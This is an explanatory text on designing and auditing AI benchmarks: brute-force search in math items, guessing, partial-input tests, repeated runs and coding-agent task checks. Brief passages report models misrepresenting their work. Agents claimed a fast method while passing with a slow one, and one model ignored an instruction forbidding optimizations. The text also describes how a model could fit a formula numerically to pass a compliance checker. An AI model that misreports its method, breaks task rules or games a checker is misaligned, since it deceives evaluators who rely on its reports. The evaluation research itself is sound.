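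Look only for symmetric matrices, and start with a 3 × 3 block that has zeros on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else. This block already has rank 3, so every later row of the matrix must be a combination of the first three rows. The first three entries of a later row therefore determine the rest of it. If one later row begins (a, b, c) and another begins (d, e, f), the entry where the first row crosses the other's column has to be

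½[(a + b + c)(d + e + f) − 2(ad + be + cf)].

The same formula gives a row's own diagonal entry, which must be zero. There are 729 ways to choose three whole numbers from 1 to 9, and only 12 pass this test: the orderings of (1, 1, 4), (1, 4, 9) and (2, 2, 8). A row that begins (2, 2, 8) can't be used with one that begins (1, 1, 4), because together they produce a zero off the diagonal. The same is true of their matching reorderings. That leaves nine usable rows, and all the entries between them are positive. For example, the rows that begin (1, 1, 4) and (1, 4, 9) give ½(6 × 14 − 2 × 41) = 1. Any seven of the nine, added to the starting block, complete a 10 × 10 solution.

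This program tries 729 cases and finishes in a fraction of a second. It is formally an exhaustive search, but whoever writes it has to realise that three independent rows determine all the others, which is arguably as good an idea as (i − j)². Making the matrix larger doesn't protect much against this search either. It runs out of rows at n = 13, but allowing starting numbers above 9 supplies more.

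### Search and reasoning in the agents' programs

Balunović and colleagues print several of their agents' attempts, and it is hard to say which of them are brute force.

One item asks for 22 rooks on a 22 × 22 chessboard, with one in every row and column, so that no 5 × 5 square is empty. There are 22!, or about 10²¹, ways to place one rook in each row and column. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, running as an ordinary coding agent, put the rook for row i in column (a × i mod 22) + 1, where "mod 22" means the remainder after division by 22. It tried a = 3 and a = 7, but its program found an empty 5 × 5 square each time. With a = 9, the program found none.

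The multiplier a must have no factor in common with 22, so there are only ten to try. Four of them work: 5, 9, 13 and 17. Flash's decision to space the rooks evenly had reduced 10²¹ candidates to ten, and it found a solution among them by trial and error. The multiplier 9 works because the rooks in any five neighbouring rows are spread around the board with at most four empty columns between one rook and the next, but Flash never explained this. A contestant would have to prove it, whereas the item requires only the placement.

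The pure agent's example is a circle of 27 distinct numbers in which any three neighbours, once sorted, are evenly spaced. Choosing each number freely from the whole numbers between −100 and 100 gives about 10⁶² circles. But any two neighbours leave only three possibilities for the next number. After 0 and 2, for example, it must be 4, 1 or −2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program that relies on this restriction to shorten the search, although the instructions had forbidden optimizations. The program extends the sequence one number at a time and backtracks when no valid number is left. Each starting pair allows at most 3²⁵ sequences, or about 850 billion, and the program found a solution from the first pair it tried.

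On the misprinted divisor problem, GPT-4o, acting as the inference agent, changed its approach after its first program ran out of time. That program had counted the divisors of every whole number up to a million. The second considered only products of powers of the first six primes, because such numbers have many divisors. That left 4,096 candidates, and one of them worked.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) has a more useful vocabulary for these cases than "brute force" alone. It sorts solutions by the main purpose of their code:

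- *Empirical discovery* computes small cases to reveal a pattern.
- *Algorithmic search* runs through a large space of candidates.
- *Computation offloading* does exact arithmetic or algebra once the model knows what to compute.
- *Conjecture verification* checks a result that the model has already derived.

A benchmark builder who wants to test whether a model has an idea will usually object only to algorithmic search. But the scheme assigns each solution a single purpose, and the rook solution has at least two, because the model guessed a form for the answer and then searched for an answer of that form.

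### Puzzles with a short solution and a long one

In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied how often models use brute-force search when an insight would be enough. They collected 242 mathematical and 236 logic puzzles from the website Braingle, many of which can be solved either way.

In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. The clues imply that their amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3 worked out the ratio and then tested the possible amounts. There are 142,857 pairs in that ratio within the limit, which a computer can check quickly but a person could not realistically check by hand.

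When a prompt warned that brute force would earn no credit, o3 wrote the digit rotation as an equation. Let Sue's amount have n digits, with first digit d and the remaining digits forming the number R. Sue then has d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R dollars and Sandy has 10R + d. Putting these into the ratio gives

65R = d(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

The bracket isn't divisible by 5, so d must be 5, and 13 must then divide the bracket. For amounts of up to six digits this happens only at n = 6, which gives $538,461 for Sue and $384,615 for Sandy. If the puzzle asked for 60-digit amounts, a brute-force search would fail, but the equation would still give the answer, because the lengths that work are the multiples of six.

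Han and colleagues used o3 to judge which solutions relied on brute force. On the mathematical puzzles, o3's own rate of brute-force solutions fell from 13.0% with an ordinary prompt to 6.3% with the prompt that forbade brute force and demanded full justification. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell only from 20.0% to 17.6%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 40.8% to 38.4%. o3's accuracy was 79.6% with either prompt. It could apparently solve many of the puzzles another way when told not to use brute force, so a brute-force solution doesn't show that a system was unable to find a different one.

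These rates depend on a judge that was also grading its own work and saw only the written solutions. A model that found the answer by search and then wrote a neat derivation would count as insightful. Some human solutions on Braingle also used brute force. Among the mathematical puzzles o3 answered with the ordinary prompt, the judge put the human rate at 11.0%, close to o3's, though humans and o3 mostly used brute force on different puzzles.

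### Choices after a flag

If a search agent solves an item, the builder should read the agent's program before deciding what to do. A program that contains the intended idea is no reason to change the item. If the program bypasses the idea, the builder has several options.

**Enlarging the parameters** is the natural repair for the matrix item at n = 3 and for the digit puzzle. In *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) asked AI agents for efficient ways to compute a partition function, a sum over all the states of a physical system. They tested the programs on systems of at most 16 particles with two states each. These systems were small enough that some programs passed with a slow method, even though the agent claimed to have used a fast one.

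The grid sizes explain why. On an L × L grid, a slow method that works row by row takes roughly L × 2²ᴸ steps, and the fast method takes roughly n³, where n = L² is the number of particles. On a 4 × 4 grid, the slow method takes about 1,000 steps and the fast one about 4,000, so the test gave the fast method no advantage. On a 20 × 20 grid, the slow method takes about 20 trillion steps and the fast one about 64 million. Zhao and Zhao caught the mismatches with an automated audit of the claimed running times, but the audit also rejected a correct formula from DeepSeek V4-Pro because it was written in terms of n instead of L.

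Larger parameters also prevent the builder from using the slow solver that confirms the reference answer on small cases, and they lead to longer answers, which make copying errors more likely.

A benchmark can ask for a general method by accepting a program as the answer. This removes copying errors and lets the builder test the program on problems too large to solve by search.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) disabled code execution because models in earlier runs had used it for brute-force calculations, which caused timeouts and errors, and had generally done worse than without it. Models can't run large searches without code, but they can still search in their written reasoning. In a MathConstruct item that asks for 32 pairs of numbers satisfying an equation, both o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried small values of the difference between the two numbers. o1 recognised 6, 12, 20 and 30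 as products of consecutive whole numbers and solved every variation. Flash Thinking missed 12, guessed that it could keep multiplying by 3 or 10, and solved none.

**Evaluators should report scores with and without tools.** *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reports both for seven models on 1,000 competition problems. These came from a pool of 3,472, of which a language model had judged 1,679 to be problems where Python is useful but not sufficient. The table shows four of the results.

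| | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% |

Access to Python reduced GPT-5's lead over o4-mini from 22 points to under eight, and it put Claude Opus 4 well ahead of GPT-4.1-mini instead of slightly behind. A single score would have hidden these changes. The results also show that screening items by reading them can miss brute-force shortcuts. The judge assessed whether Python alone could produce a full solution, but the score counted only the final answer, which a search can find without the argument for it.

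Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that models reasoned worse when they could use Python, enumerating cases instead of proving results. For all seven models, solutions written with Python omitted more of the reference solution's steps. But a correct solution that uses a different argument can also omit those steps, and when GPT-5 compared pairs of solutions for errors, it preferred the ones written with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The evidence that code changes how models solve problems is stronger than the evidence that it always makes their reasoning worse.

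**Dropping the item** makes sense when the problem has no larger version and a search is as easy as the intended solution, as may be the case for a puzzle about one particular eight-digit number. Dropping every searchable item would be a mistake for a benchmark meant to cover working mathematics, where people routinely use computers.

The builder can also keep items where search helps and label them. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, labels each of its 14 problem families as resistant to search, able to benefit from it, or unclassified. Readers can then see whether a model's advantage comes mainly from the families where search helps.

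### Whether to exclude computation

Benchmark builders disagree about whether search is a fault. MathConstruct excludes it because the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning, and a model that lists candidates until one fits hasn't shown any. Competition problems also stand in for harder ones. Another 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 has no value in itself, so a problem that asks for one is useful only if success on it predicts success where search is impossible.

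Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, exclude some kinds of computation from a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems called HorizonMath. Many of its items give an integral or a similar expression and ask for a *closed form*, a finite formula built from standard functions and constants. One integral from physics is approximately 1.77425. Any numerical library can compute it to a hundred digits, so a program that did this would match the reference value without answering the question. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

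Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

HorizonMath tells the two kinds of answer apart with a *compliance checker*, a language model that reads the proposed solutions and rejects any that use forbidden operations such as numerical integration, numerical root-finding and hard-coded constants. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at extra-high effort in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved ten problems and gave another 50 answers that matched numerically but that the checker rejected. Without the checker, it would have scored 53% instead of 9%.

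The checker may have been wrong about some of the 50. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject an unusual but legitimate answer and accept one that exploits a loophole. It also examines only the submitted answer, not how the model found it. A model could compute the integral to 50 digits, have a program test thousands of formulas against that value, and submit the one that fits. That formula would satisfy the rules even though the model found it by search instead of deriving it. HorizonMath prints at most five significant figures in the prompt to discourage this, but a model that can run code can calculate the other digits from the integral.

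That may be acceptable for an unsolved problem, where the formula is valuable however someone finds it. Epoch AI takes this view further in its collection of open problems, a separate benchmark from the FrontierMath tiers it had to correct. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, models get Python, a command line, web search and a budget of a million output tokens, and they try each problem four times. No rule forbids brute-force search. The problems are meant to be infeasible to solve that way but feasible to check, and all of them have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians. Some verifiers also use a time limit to rule out brute force. For example, a program that factors certain large integers quickly enough would almost certainly contain a mathematical breakthrough, since known methods are too slow.

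In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, board member Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester says he would be a little disappointed to see problems solved by "clever brute force" and existing ideas, but expects that specialists would still be interested. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, also on the board, points out that many of the problems, particularly those that require a new record, can be judged only after someone reads the solution. The reader has to check whether the model did something new or just scaled up old ideas or computing power. Litt also warns that some verifiers may test for less than the problem requires.

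Whether to allow bulk search depends on what the score is supposed to show. Bulk search should not count towards a score meant to show that a model can find ideas. But if the score is meant to show that a system can produce results mathematicians want, banning a method they would use themselves makes it less informative. Problems with known answers rarely support this second claim, because producing the answer again has no value of its own.

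### What a failed search shows

When the pure agent fails, the builder learns only that one program, written by one model, found nothing in two minutes. The item may still be easy to search. The program may have had a bug that the agent had no chance to fix, or it may have tried the candidates in an unlucky order. For example, the naive program would fail on the matrix item at n = 10, but the program that tries 729 cases would solve it immediately.

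Extra computing power helps much more with some items than with others. A 64-core machine running for a day has about 46,000 times the compute budget of MathConstruct's agent. In an exhaustive search with nine choices per entry, that is enough to fill in only about five more entries, since 9⁵ is about 59,000. But it is easily enough for a program that needs an hour instead of the agent's two minutes. Builders should therefore be most suspicious of items where the agent's program was making progress when its time ran out.

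A better model matters more, because it can write better programs. The two models used in the published searches scored 5% or less on MathConstruct without code, while GPT-5 scored 82.0%, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current agent could do. The closest work from 2026 uses different protocols. *ToolGate* (2026), a system for generating scientific problems, selects for the opposite property, keeping only problems that a model can't solve without tools. Of 478 candidates with verified answers, its models solved 343 without tools. An agent with tools then solved 130 of the remaining 135.

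Those 130 show how far a modern agent can get on problems that a model can't solve unaided, but tools weren't the only difference between the two. The agent could work over many turns in its own workspace, while the model without tools had to answer in a single call. *ToolGate* also cautions that a different model, budget or passing threshold would change the result for some candidates. The same applies to any list of items that a search agent "cannot solve".

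Repeating MathConstruct's check with a current model would also raise a new problem, because the pure agent is instructed to reason before it writes code. A model that can solve most of the items by reasoning may work out (i − j)², put it in a program and call the result brute force. A high score would therefore not mean that many of the benchmark's items can be solved by search.

Running the same program at larger sizes would help to separate the two cases. If a program solves the matrix item at n = 6, the builder can change only n and rerun it at n = 8, 10 and 20. A program that uses (i − j)² will finish immediately every time. One that tries large numbers of matrices will soon exceed any time limit, and its success at n = 6 is then a good reason to remove that variation.

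## Screening out guesses and answers given away by the question

Even without running a search, a system can skip the intended idea by guessing the answer from a few small cases or by picking the right option from a list because the others look wrong. Benchmark builders make guessing harder by asking for answers with many possible values and by testing several variations of each item. To find items that give away their own answers, they hide part of each one and check whether models still get it right.

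### Large answers that are easy to guess

FrontierMath's problems are meant to be "guessproof", which Besiroglu and colleagues define as having less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly without the mathematical work. The answers are therefore large numbers or complicated objects, and reviewers checked whether problems were guessproof. The 1% figure is a design target and was not measured, as the second reviews counted problems that needed correction rather than successful guesses.

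A large answer can still be easy to guess. The number of ways to cover a 2 × 50 board with dominoes has 11 digits, so a random 11-digit number has about one chance in 90 billion of being right. But a solver can count the coverings of the first few boards, get 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and recognise the Fibonacci sequence. They can then continue it to 50 columns without knowing why the pattern holds. Guessing this way is easier when fewer natural formulas fit the small cases, and here there is really only one. A benchmark builder can test for this by giving a model the small cases without the problem and asking it to continue the sequence.

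Answers are harder to guess when a problem requires a mathematical object instead of a number. Balunović and colleagues point to an Olympiad problem that appears in both MathConstruct and an earlier benchmark, Omni-MATH. The task is to write the numbers from 1 to n² on an n × n board so that it has as few "uphill paths" as possible. These paths start at a square lower than all its neighbours and keep moving to a higher neighbour. Omni-MATH accepts the minimum, 2n(n − 1) + 1, as the answer. A program can find the minimum for n = 1, 2 and 3 by trying every board, and a solver could guess the formula from the results, which are 1, 5 and 13. MathConstruct requires a board that attains the minimum, which a solver can't get from the formula alone.

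### Variations and robust accuracy

Testing several variations also helps screen out guesses. If a guess succeeds with probability g on each of k independent variations, it passes all of them with probability gᵏ. For g = 0.2 and k = 4, that is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one chance in 625. The guesser's expected average accuracy would be 20%, but its expected robust accuracy would be only 0.16%.

The calculation fails when the guesses are correlated. Suppose the model guesses one general formula, which is right 20% of the time, and uses it for all four variations. It then passes all four 20% of the time, which is 125 times the rate calculated for independent guesses. If it does this on half the items and makes a fresh guess for each variation on the other half, it passes all four about 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0016). Variations therefore do little to screen out a correct pattern that the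 model spotted but can't justify. They work better against answers that are right only for particular parameters.

One MathConstruct item asks for sequences in which the entry at position j, counting from zero, is the number of times j appears. For example, (2, 0, 2, 0) contains two 0s, no 1s, two 2s and no 3s. When asked for ten such sequences, OpenAI's o1 correctly listed ten of the well-known "self-describing numbers", which are the only ten whose entries are all single digits. It failed when asked for 17, although the same construction works with larger entries. Balunović and colleagues suspect it failed because typical examples on the internet contain only single digits. o1 solved three of the four variations, so it scores 75% in average accuracy but zero in robust accuracy, which requires solving all four. The zero seems fairer, since a solver who knew the rule could have continued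 the list.

Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini averaged 60.5% but had a robust accuracy of 41.3%. Very different models would produce the same two scores, so the 19-point gap is not enough to show that o3-mini was guessing. The table assumes four variations of every item, close to MathConstruct's average of 3.8.

| Explanation | Behaviour that gives about 60.5% average and 41.3% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
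| Slips | The model can solve 68.8% of the items but makes a mistake on 12% of their variations |
| Guesses | It can solve 40.5% of the items, and on the others it guesses right about a third of the time |
| Harder parameters | It solves 41.3% of the items at every size, and another 25.6% at every size but the largest |

Depending on what explains its gap, o3-mini can solve between about 40% and 69% of the items. Independent guesses probably explain the smallest part of the gap. MathConstruct's answers are mostly large objects that are hard to guess, and a correct guess at the general pattern would usually pass every variation and so add nothing to the gap. Slips and harder parameters are more likely explanations, since errors become more common as answers grow.

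Rerunning each variation several times would help to separate the causes. A slip should disappear in some of the reruns. If the parameters are too large, the model should fail the largest variation nearly every time and pass the others. Wrong guesses are easiest to recognise by reading the responses, especially when one incorrect formula produced several of the answers.

### Consistency on easy questions

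*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated runs with variations of each prompt. The benchmark has 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly on all four attempts at each of the four prompts, or 16 times in total.

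The builder needs to both repeat the same prompt and test variants of it. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. A model that always answered "four" would pass every repetition of this prompt but fail a variant with a different number of mugs. Repeating the same prompt catches a model that can count the mugs but sometimes miscounts.

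The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they could produce correct answers for every family within four attempts. But on average they earned full credit for only 85.8% of the families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and earned full credit for 92.4% of families. The weakest model earned full credit for only 18.6%.

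If Astra's errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in relatively few families, which suggests specific weaknesses rather than a small risk of failure everywhere. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, including many miscounted objects and misjudged positions.

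These scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. That figure can't be compared with Astra's 92.4%, because Astra's score required 16 correct answers.

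Hard problems produce inconsistent results too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and the other in Epoch AI's own test setup. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same, making eight in total. The mathematician Naskręcki analysed 11 attempts at a problem of his from this tier, whose answer is a large integer reached in seven steps. Only one attempt was correct, though the 11 together found most of the steps. A model that got each step right 71% of the time, independently, would also succeed about once in 11 attempts. This looks much more like slips than guessing. Requiring such a model to pass every time would give it no credit for work it can often do, so it is better to report both scores.

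### Guessing from a list of options

Multiple-choice questions are much easier to guess. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of intuition about training neural networks, estimates the effect by changing the number of options. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) assumes that a model knows the answer to a share a of the questions and picks at random on the others. With k options, its accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)/k.

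A model that scores 70% with four options would answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and another 10% by luck. With ten options, its score would fall to 64%. The formula closely fitted the results of all four models tested with up to ten options (R² of at least 0.94). But it is a simplification, because a model that can't work out the answer may still be able to rule out some options.

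More options don't always lower the score noticeably. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared questions with 5 and 11 options. On school mathematics, the change made no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models, but on simpler reasoning tasks it affected the final choices of every model. The formula suggests one reason for the mathematics result. If a model knows 90% of the answers, going from 5 options to 11 lowers its expected score by only about one point.

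Removing the options altogether has a larger effect. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice accuracy with free-response accuracy, as scored by the most favourable of three graders. Multiple-choice scores were higher by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5 in Arabic, the difference was 32 points. Lucky guesses explain only part of such a gap, because a model may also recognise an answer it couldn't have recalled.

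### Hiding part of the question

The options can also give away the answer. Suppose the domino item offers these four:

- 1,275
- 12,586,269,025
- 20,365,011,074
- 562,949,953,421,312

The second and third options are neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. Because the builder included a plausible wrong answer, someone who hasn't seen the question may suspect that one of these two is the answer and the other a common mistake, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in two.

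A *partial-input test* checks for such clues by withholding something the solver should need. The builder can show only the options, or ask the question about the mugs without the picture. If models still do better than chance, the remaining text contains clues to the answer.

The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence. It labeled about 67% of the pairs in a standard dataset correctly, twice what guessing would give. The people paid to write the second sentences had left clues, such as writing "nobody" to make a contradiction.

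*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used a similar test on current benchmarks. It trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and the model did far better than chance on several popular datasets. Training makes this a demanding test because the model can learn habits of a dataset's writers that an untrained model might not detect.

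A simpler baseline can miss these clues. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports one that ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.09% on 3,842 questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Knowing which answers are popular therefore helps little in answering that benchmark's questions, but the options may contain other clues that this baseline can't use.

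When a model picks the right option without seeing the question, the builder can replace the wrong options or ask for a free response. One correct answer is weak grounds for doing so, because random guessing would get about 250 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Three independent random guesses would all be right on only about 16 of them.

The question format also matters. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. A single format was a poor measure of how hard each question was for a given model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 out of 1. Averaging all 32 formats raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that beat chance. A builder should therefore repeat a partial-input test in several formats before changing individual items.

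### Whether the model uses what it is given

A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. Someone who sees only the options Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice can reasonably guess that the question is about the capital of France. A person who answers "Paris" on that basis knows some geography, and would presumably change the answer if the question turned out to be about the largest port.

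This objection limits what a partial-input score can show. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when it sees both the question and the options, and 45 when it sees only the options. It needed the question for at least 45 of its 90 correct answers. For the others, the test shows only that it could have answered correctly without the question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gives the objection some support. Training models to reason before answering raised their accuracy more when they saw the full question than when they saw only the options, and longer reasoning did not significantly improve options-only accuracy. The models were therefore using information from the question that they could not replace by reasoning longer about the options. But even with the full question, they often still used clues in the options, following the same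 strategies as when they did not see the question.

The builder can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it instead of removing it. If the builder changes the board in the domino item to 2 × 49 and keeps the same four options, the correct answer changes from the third option to the second. A model that chose the third option because of how that option looked would now be wrong.

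*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, tested whether models use the social norms they are given. In one edition, the model has to follow norms supplied for a particular setting. The team then reversed those norms. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed with the original norms, it also passed with the reversed ones. A model that relied on its own ideas of polite behaviour would have failed many of the reversed cases, so this is strong evidence that the models used the norms they received. The test provides less evidence about the cases they had failed with the original norms.

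As a control, the medical study pairs each question with the options from another question and counts how often the model picks the option that was correct for the question the options came from. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance, because the new question doesn't point to that option. If a model stays above chance, the options alone are guiding some of its choices.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

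Even a model that reads the whole question can reach the right answer by a bad argument. In the standard classroom example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. A variation such as 17/74 exposes the flaw, because crossing out the sevens also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

Variations can't expose a missing argument when the conclusion is true in general. In the MathConstruct item about 32 pairs of numbers, o1 relied on the pattern it had spotted in small cases. It stated that the expression

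4d³ − 15d² + 12d + 4

is a perfect square precisely when d, the difference between the two numbers, is a product of consecutive whole numbers. Its printed answer gives no reason. The reason is short, because the expression factors as (d − 2)²(4d + 1). Apart from d = 2, it is a square exactly when 4d + 1 is a square. That square must be odd, so 4d + 1 = (2m + 1)² for some whole number m, which gives d = m(m + 1).

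The verifier correctly accepted o1's pairs, since the item requires only examples, but passing doesn't show that o1 could prove its claim.

Early results on full proofs suggested that this difference was large. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked models' complete solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model scored less than 5%. At about the same time, Balunović and colleagues reported that the best models scored around 87% on AIME 2024, an easier American competition that asks only for whole-number answers. The comparison mixes the effect of grading the argument with the effect of harder problems. It also doesn't measure how often models reach right answers through wrong reasoning, because most of the Olympiad problems ask for a proof and have no separate final answer. Both results predate the much stronger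 models of 2026.

A benchmark can measure the overlap directly by scoring the answer and the argument separately. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, distinguishes correct answers based on the right analogy from those based on a wrong one. It also identifies responses in which the solver had the right idea but filled in one or two cells incorrectly, and reports accuracy with and without these responses. Separate scores therefore help with false failures as well as false passes. However, the *ARCANA* team had to evaluate every response by hand.

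Human grading also adds errors. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews a century of evidence that graders disagree. In one study of computing education, 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a British medical examination, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Mathematical proofs probably leave less room for disagreement than clinical performance does, but a benchmark builder still needs at least two people to grade some of the same responses to check this. Language models can grade more cheaply, but they have accepted incomplete proofs.

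Formal proof avoids most of this disagreement. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires an AI system to prove or disprove each of 68 open conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the benchmark asked only whether each conjecture was true, guessing at random would score about 50%. With a proof required, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The budget is $300 per problem, so testing one system can cost up to $20,400. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the conjecture in words.

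Checking the reasoning behind every answer is impractical for most benchmarks, but graders can check a sample. If a grader reads 50 randomly chosen correct answers and finds that five rest on faulty reasoning, the estimated rate of faulty reasoning is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. That estimate is too imprecise to adjust individual models' scores, but it is precise enough to tell whether correct answers usually come with sound reasoning.

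## Applying the checks to coding-agent tasks

A coding agent works in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and tools. Its answer is usually the final state of that container rather than text that a parser could extract. The verifier is a set of tests that run the changed software. The given-answer check becomes a *reference-solution run*, in which the builder applies the known solution and every test must pass. The simplest negative control becomes a *do-nothing run*, in which nobody changes the files and the tests must fail.

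### A broken task that passes both checks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds each task from a fault that someone reported and a developer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent's changes must pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The other passes both before and after that fix, so it catches changes that break something else.

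One task concerns a function in the algebra library SymPy that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p, where only remainders after division by p matter. According to the report, the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. For example, 0 is a root of x⁵ = 289 modulo 17 because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function doesn't return it.

This task passes both checks and is still broken. The developer fixed three reported faults in one set of changes, and the tests cover all three, but the agent reads only one report. OpenAI found that models often repaired the fault they had read about and then failed the tests for the other two. The reference-solution run can't detect this because the developer who wrote both the solution and the tests knew about all three faults.

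The do-nothing run is equally easy for the verifier to judge correctly. A more demanding control would undo only one of the developer's three repairs. If the tests still passed, they wouldn't be checking that repair.

When a reference solution fails, the evaluator's setup may be at fault. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, reference solutions for a coding benchmark began to pass only after the auditor fixed the program that ran them. Four of the 113 still failed, even when each ran alone. The auditor couldn't tell whether the cause was a broken task, a test that gives different results on the same code, or a change in the environment since the benchmark came out.

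### What the reference solution may know

Bercovich sets out the Terminal-Bench rule that a reference solution may use only the information the agent has. This rule would have exposed the flaw in the SymPy task, because someone who wrote a solution from the one report would have fixed only one fault and failed the tests.

The rule matters most for tasks that ask the agent to find out what is wrong. Suppose a web server won't start because another program is using its network port. A reference solution that immediately stops that program shows that the repair works but not how an agent could have identified the program. Bercovich expects the solution to run the commands that reveal the cause before repairing anything.

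Builders also have to rerun the reference solution after changing a task, since a change that closes a loophole can make the task impossible. Cutting off internet access, for example, stops an agent from looking up the solution but may also stop it from installing a library it needs. A task that downloads the latest version of a library can break even if the builder changes nothing, so Terminal-Bench requires tasks to use fixed versions and not rely on live external services.

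The reference solution can't show why agents fail, so Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five, reading the failures, and comparing them with what the task writer said would be hard. If the writer expected the algorithm to be difficult but every agent failed on a file name, the task is hard for the wrong reason. A task is also worth a closer look if its pass rate jumps after a small change, such as installing a library in advance.

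### ProgramBench and its discarded tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild whole programs. In each of the 200 tasks, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small terminal tools to the video converter FFmpeg.

To create the tests, another agent ran the original program, recorded its behaviour, and turned the records into a median of 770 tests per task. The original program is the reference solution and is correct by definition, so the copy has to reproduce any bugs it contains.

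Yang and colleagues ran each test several times on the original program and also tried a dummy program that does nothing useful. They discarded any test that the original failed even once or that the dummy passed. An automatic screen had already flagged weak tests for rewriting, such as those that only check whether the program finishes without an error. The dummy passed an average of 3.7% of a task's tests with this screen and 18.5% without it.

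The benchmark's own reference program failed some of its tests. Yang and colleagues explain that the repeated runs are there to remove tests with unstable results. The discarded tests don't affect any model's score, but they show that the test-writing agent made mistakes or recorded behaviour that varies between runs, and a few such tests may remain. In *programbench*, an adaptation of the benchmark for the testing framework Harbor, bencalvert04 expects the original programs to average less than 100%, partly because some of the remaining tests are unstable.

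Even rare instability matters here, because a task counts as solved only if every test passes. If each of 770 tests wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, a perfect copy of the reference program would pass them all only 46% of the time (0.999⁷⁷⁰). Trial runs would seldom expose any one of these tests, since each passes ten runs in a row 99% of the time. A builder can at least publish the reference program's own score next to the models' scores, so that readers know the practical maximum.

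None of the nine models in the main evaluation solved any task, which raises the question of whether the tasks are solvable. Yang and colleagues argue that they are, because every test checks behaviour that the agent could observe by running the original program. However, an agent might not reasonably be able to find all of that behaviour. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it knew which unusual inputs to try. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option, but a documented option can still behave unexpectedly on an input that nobody would think to test.

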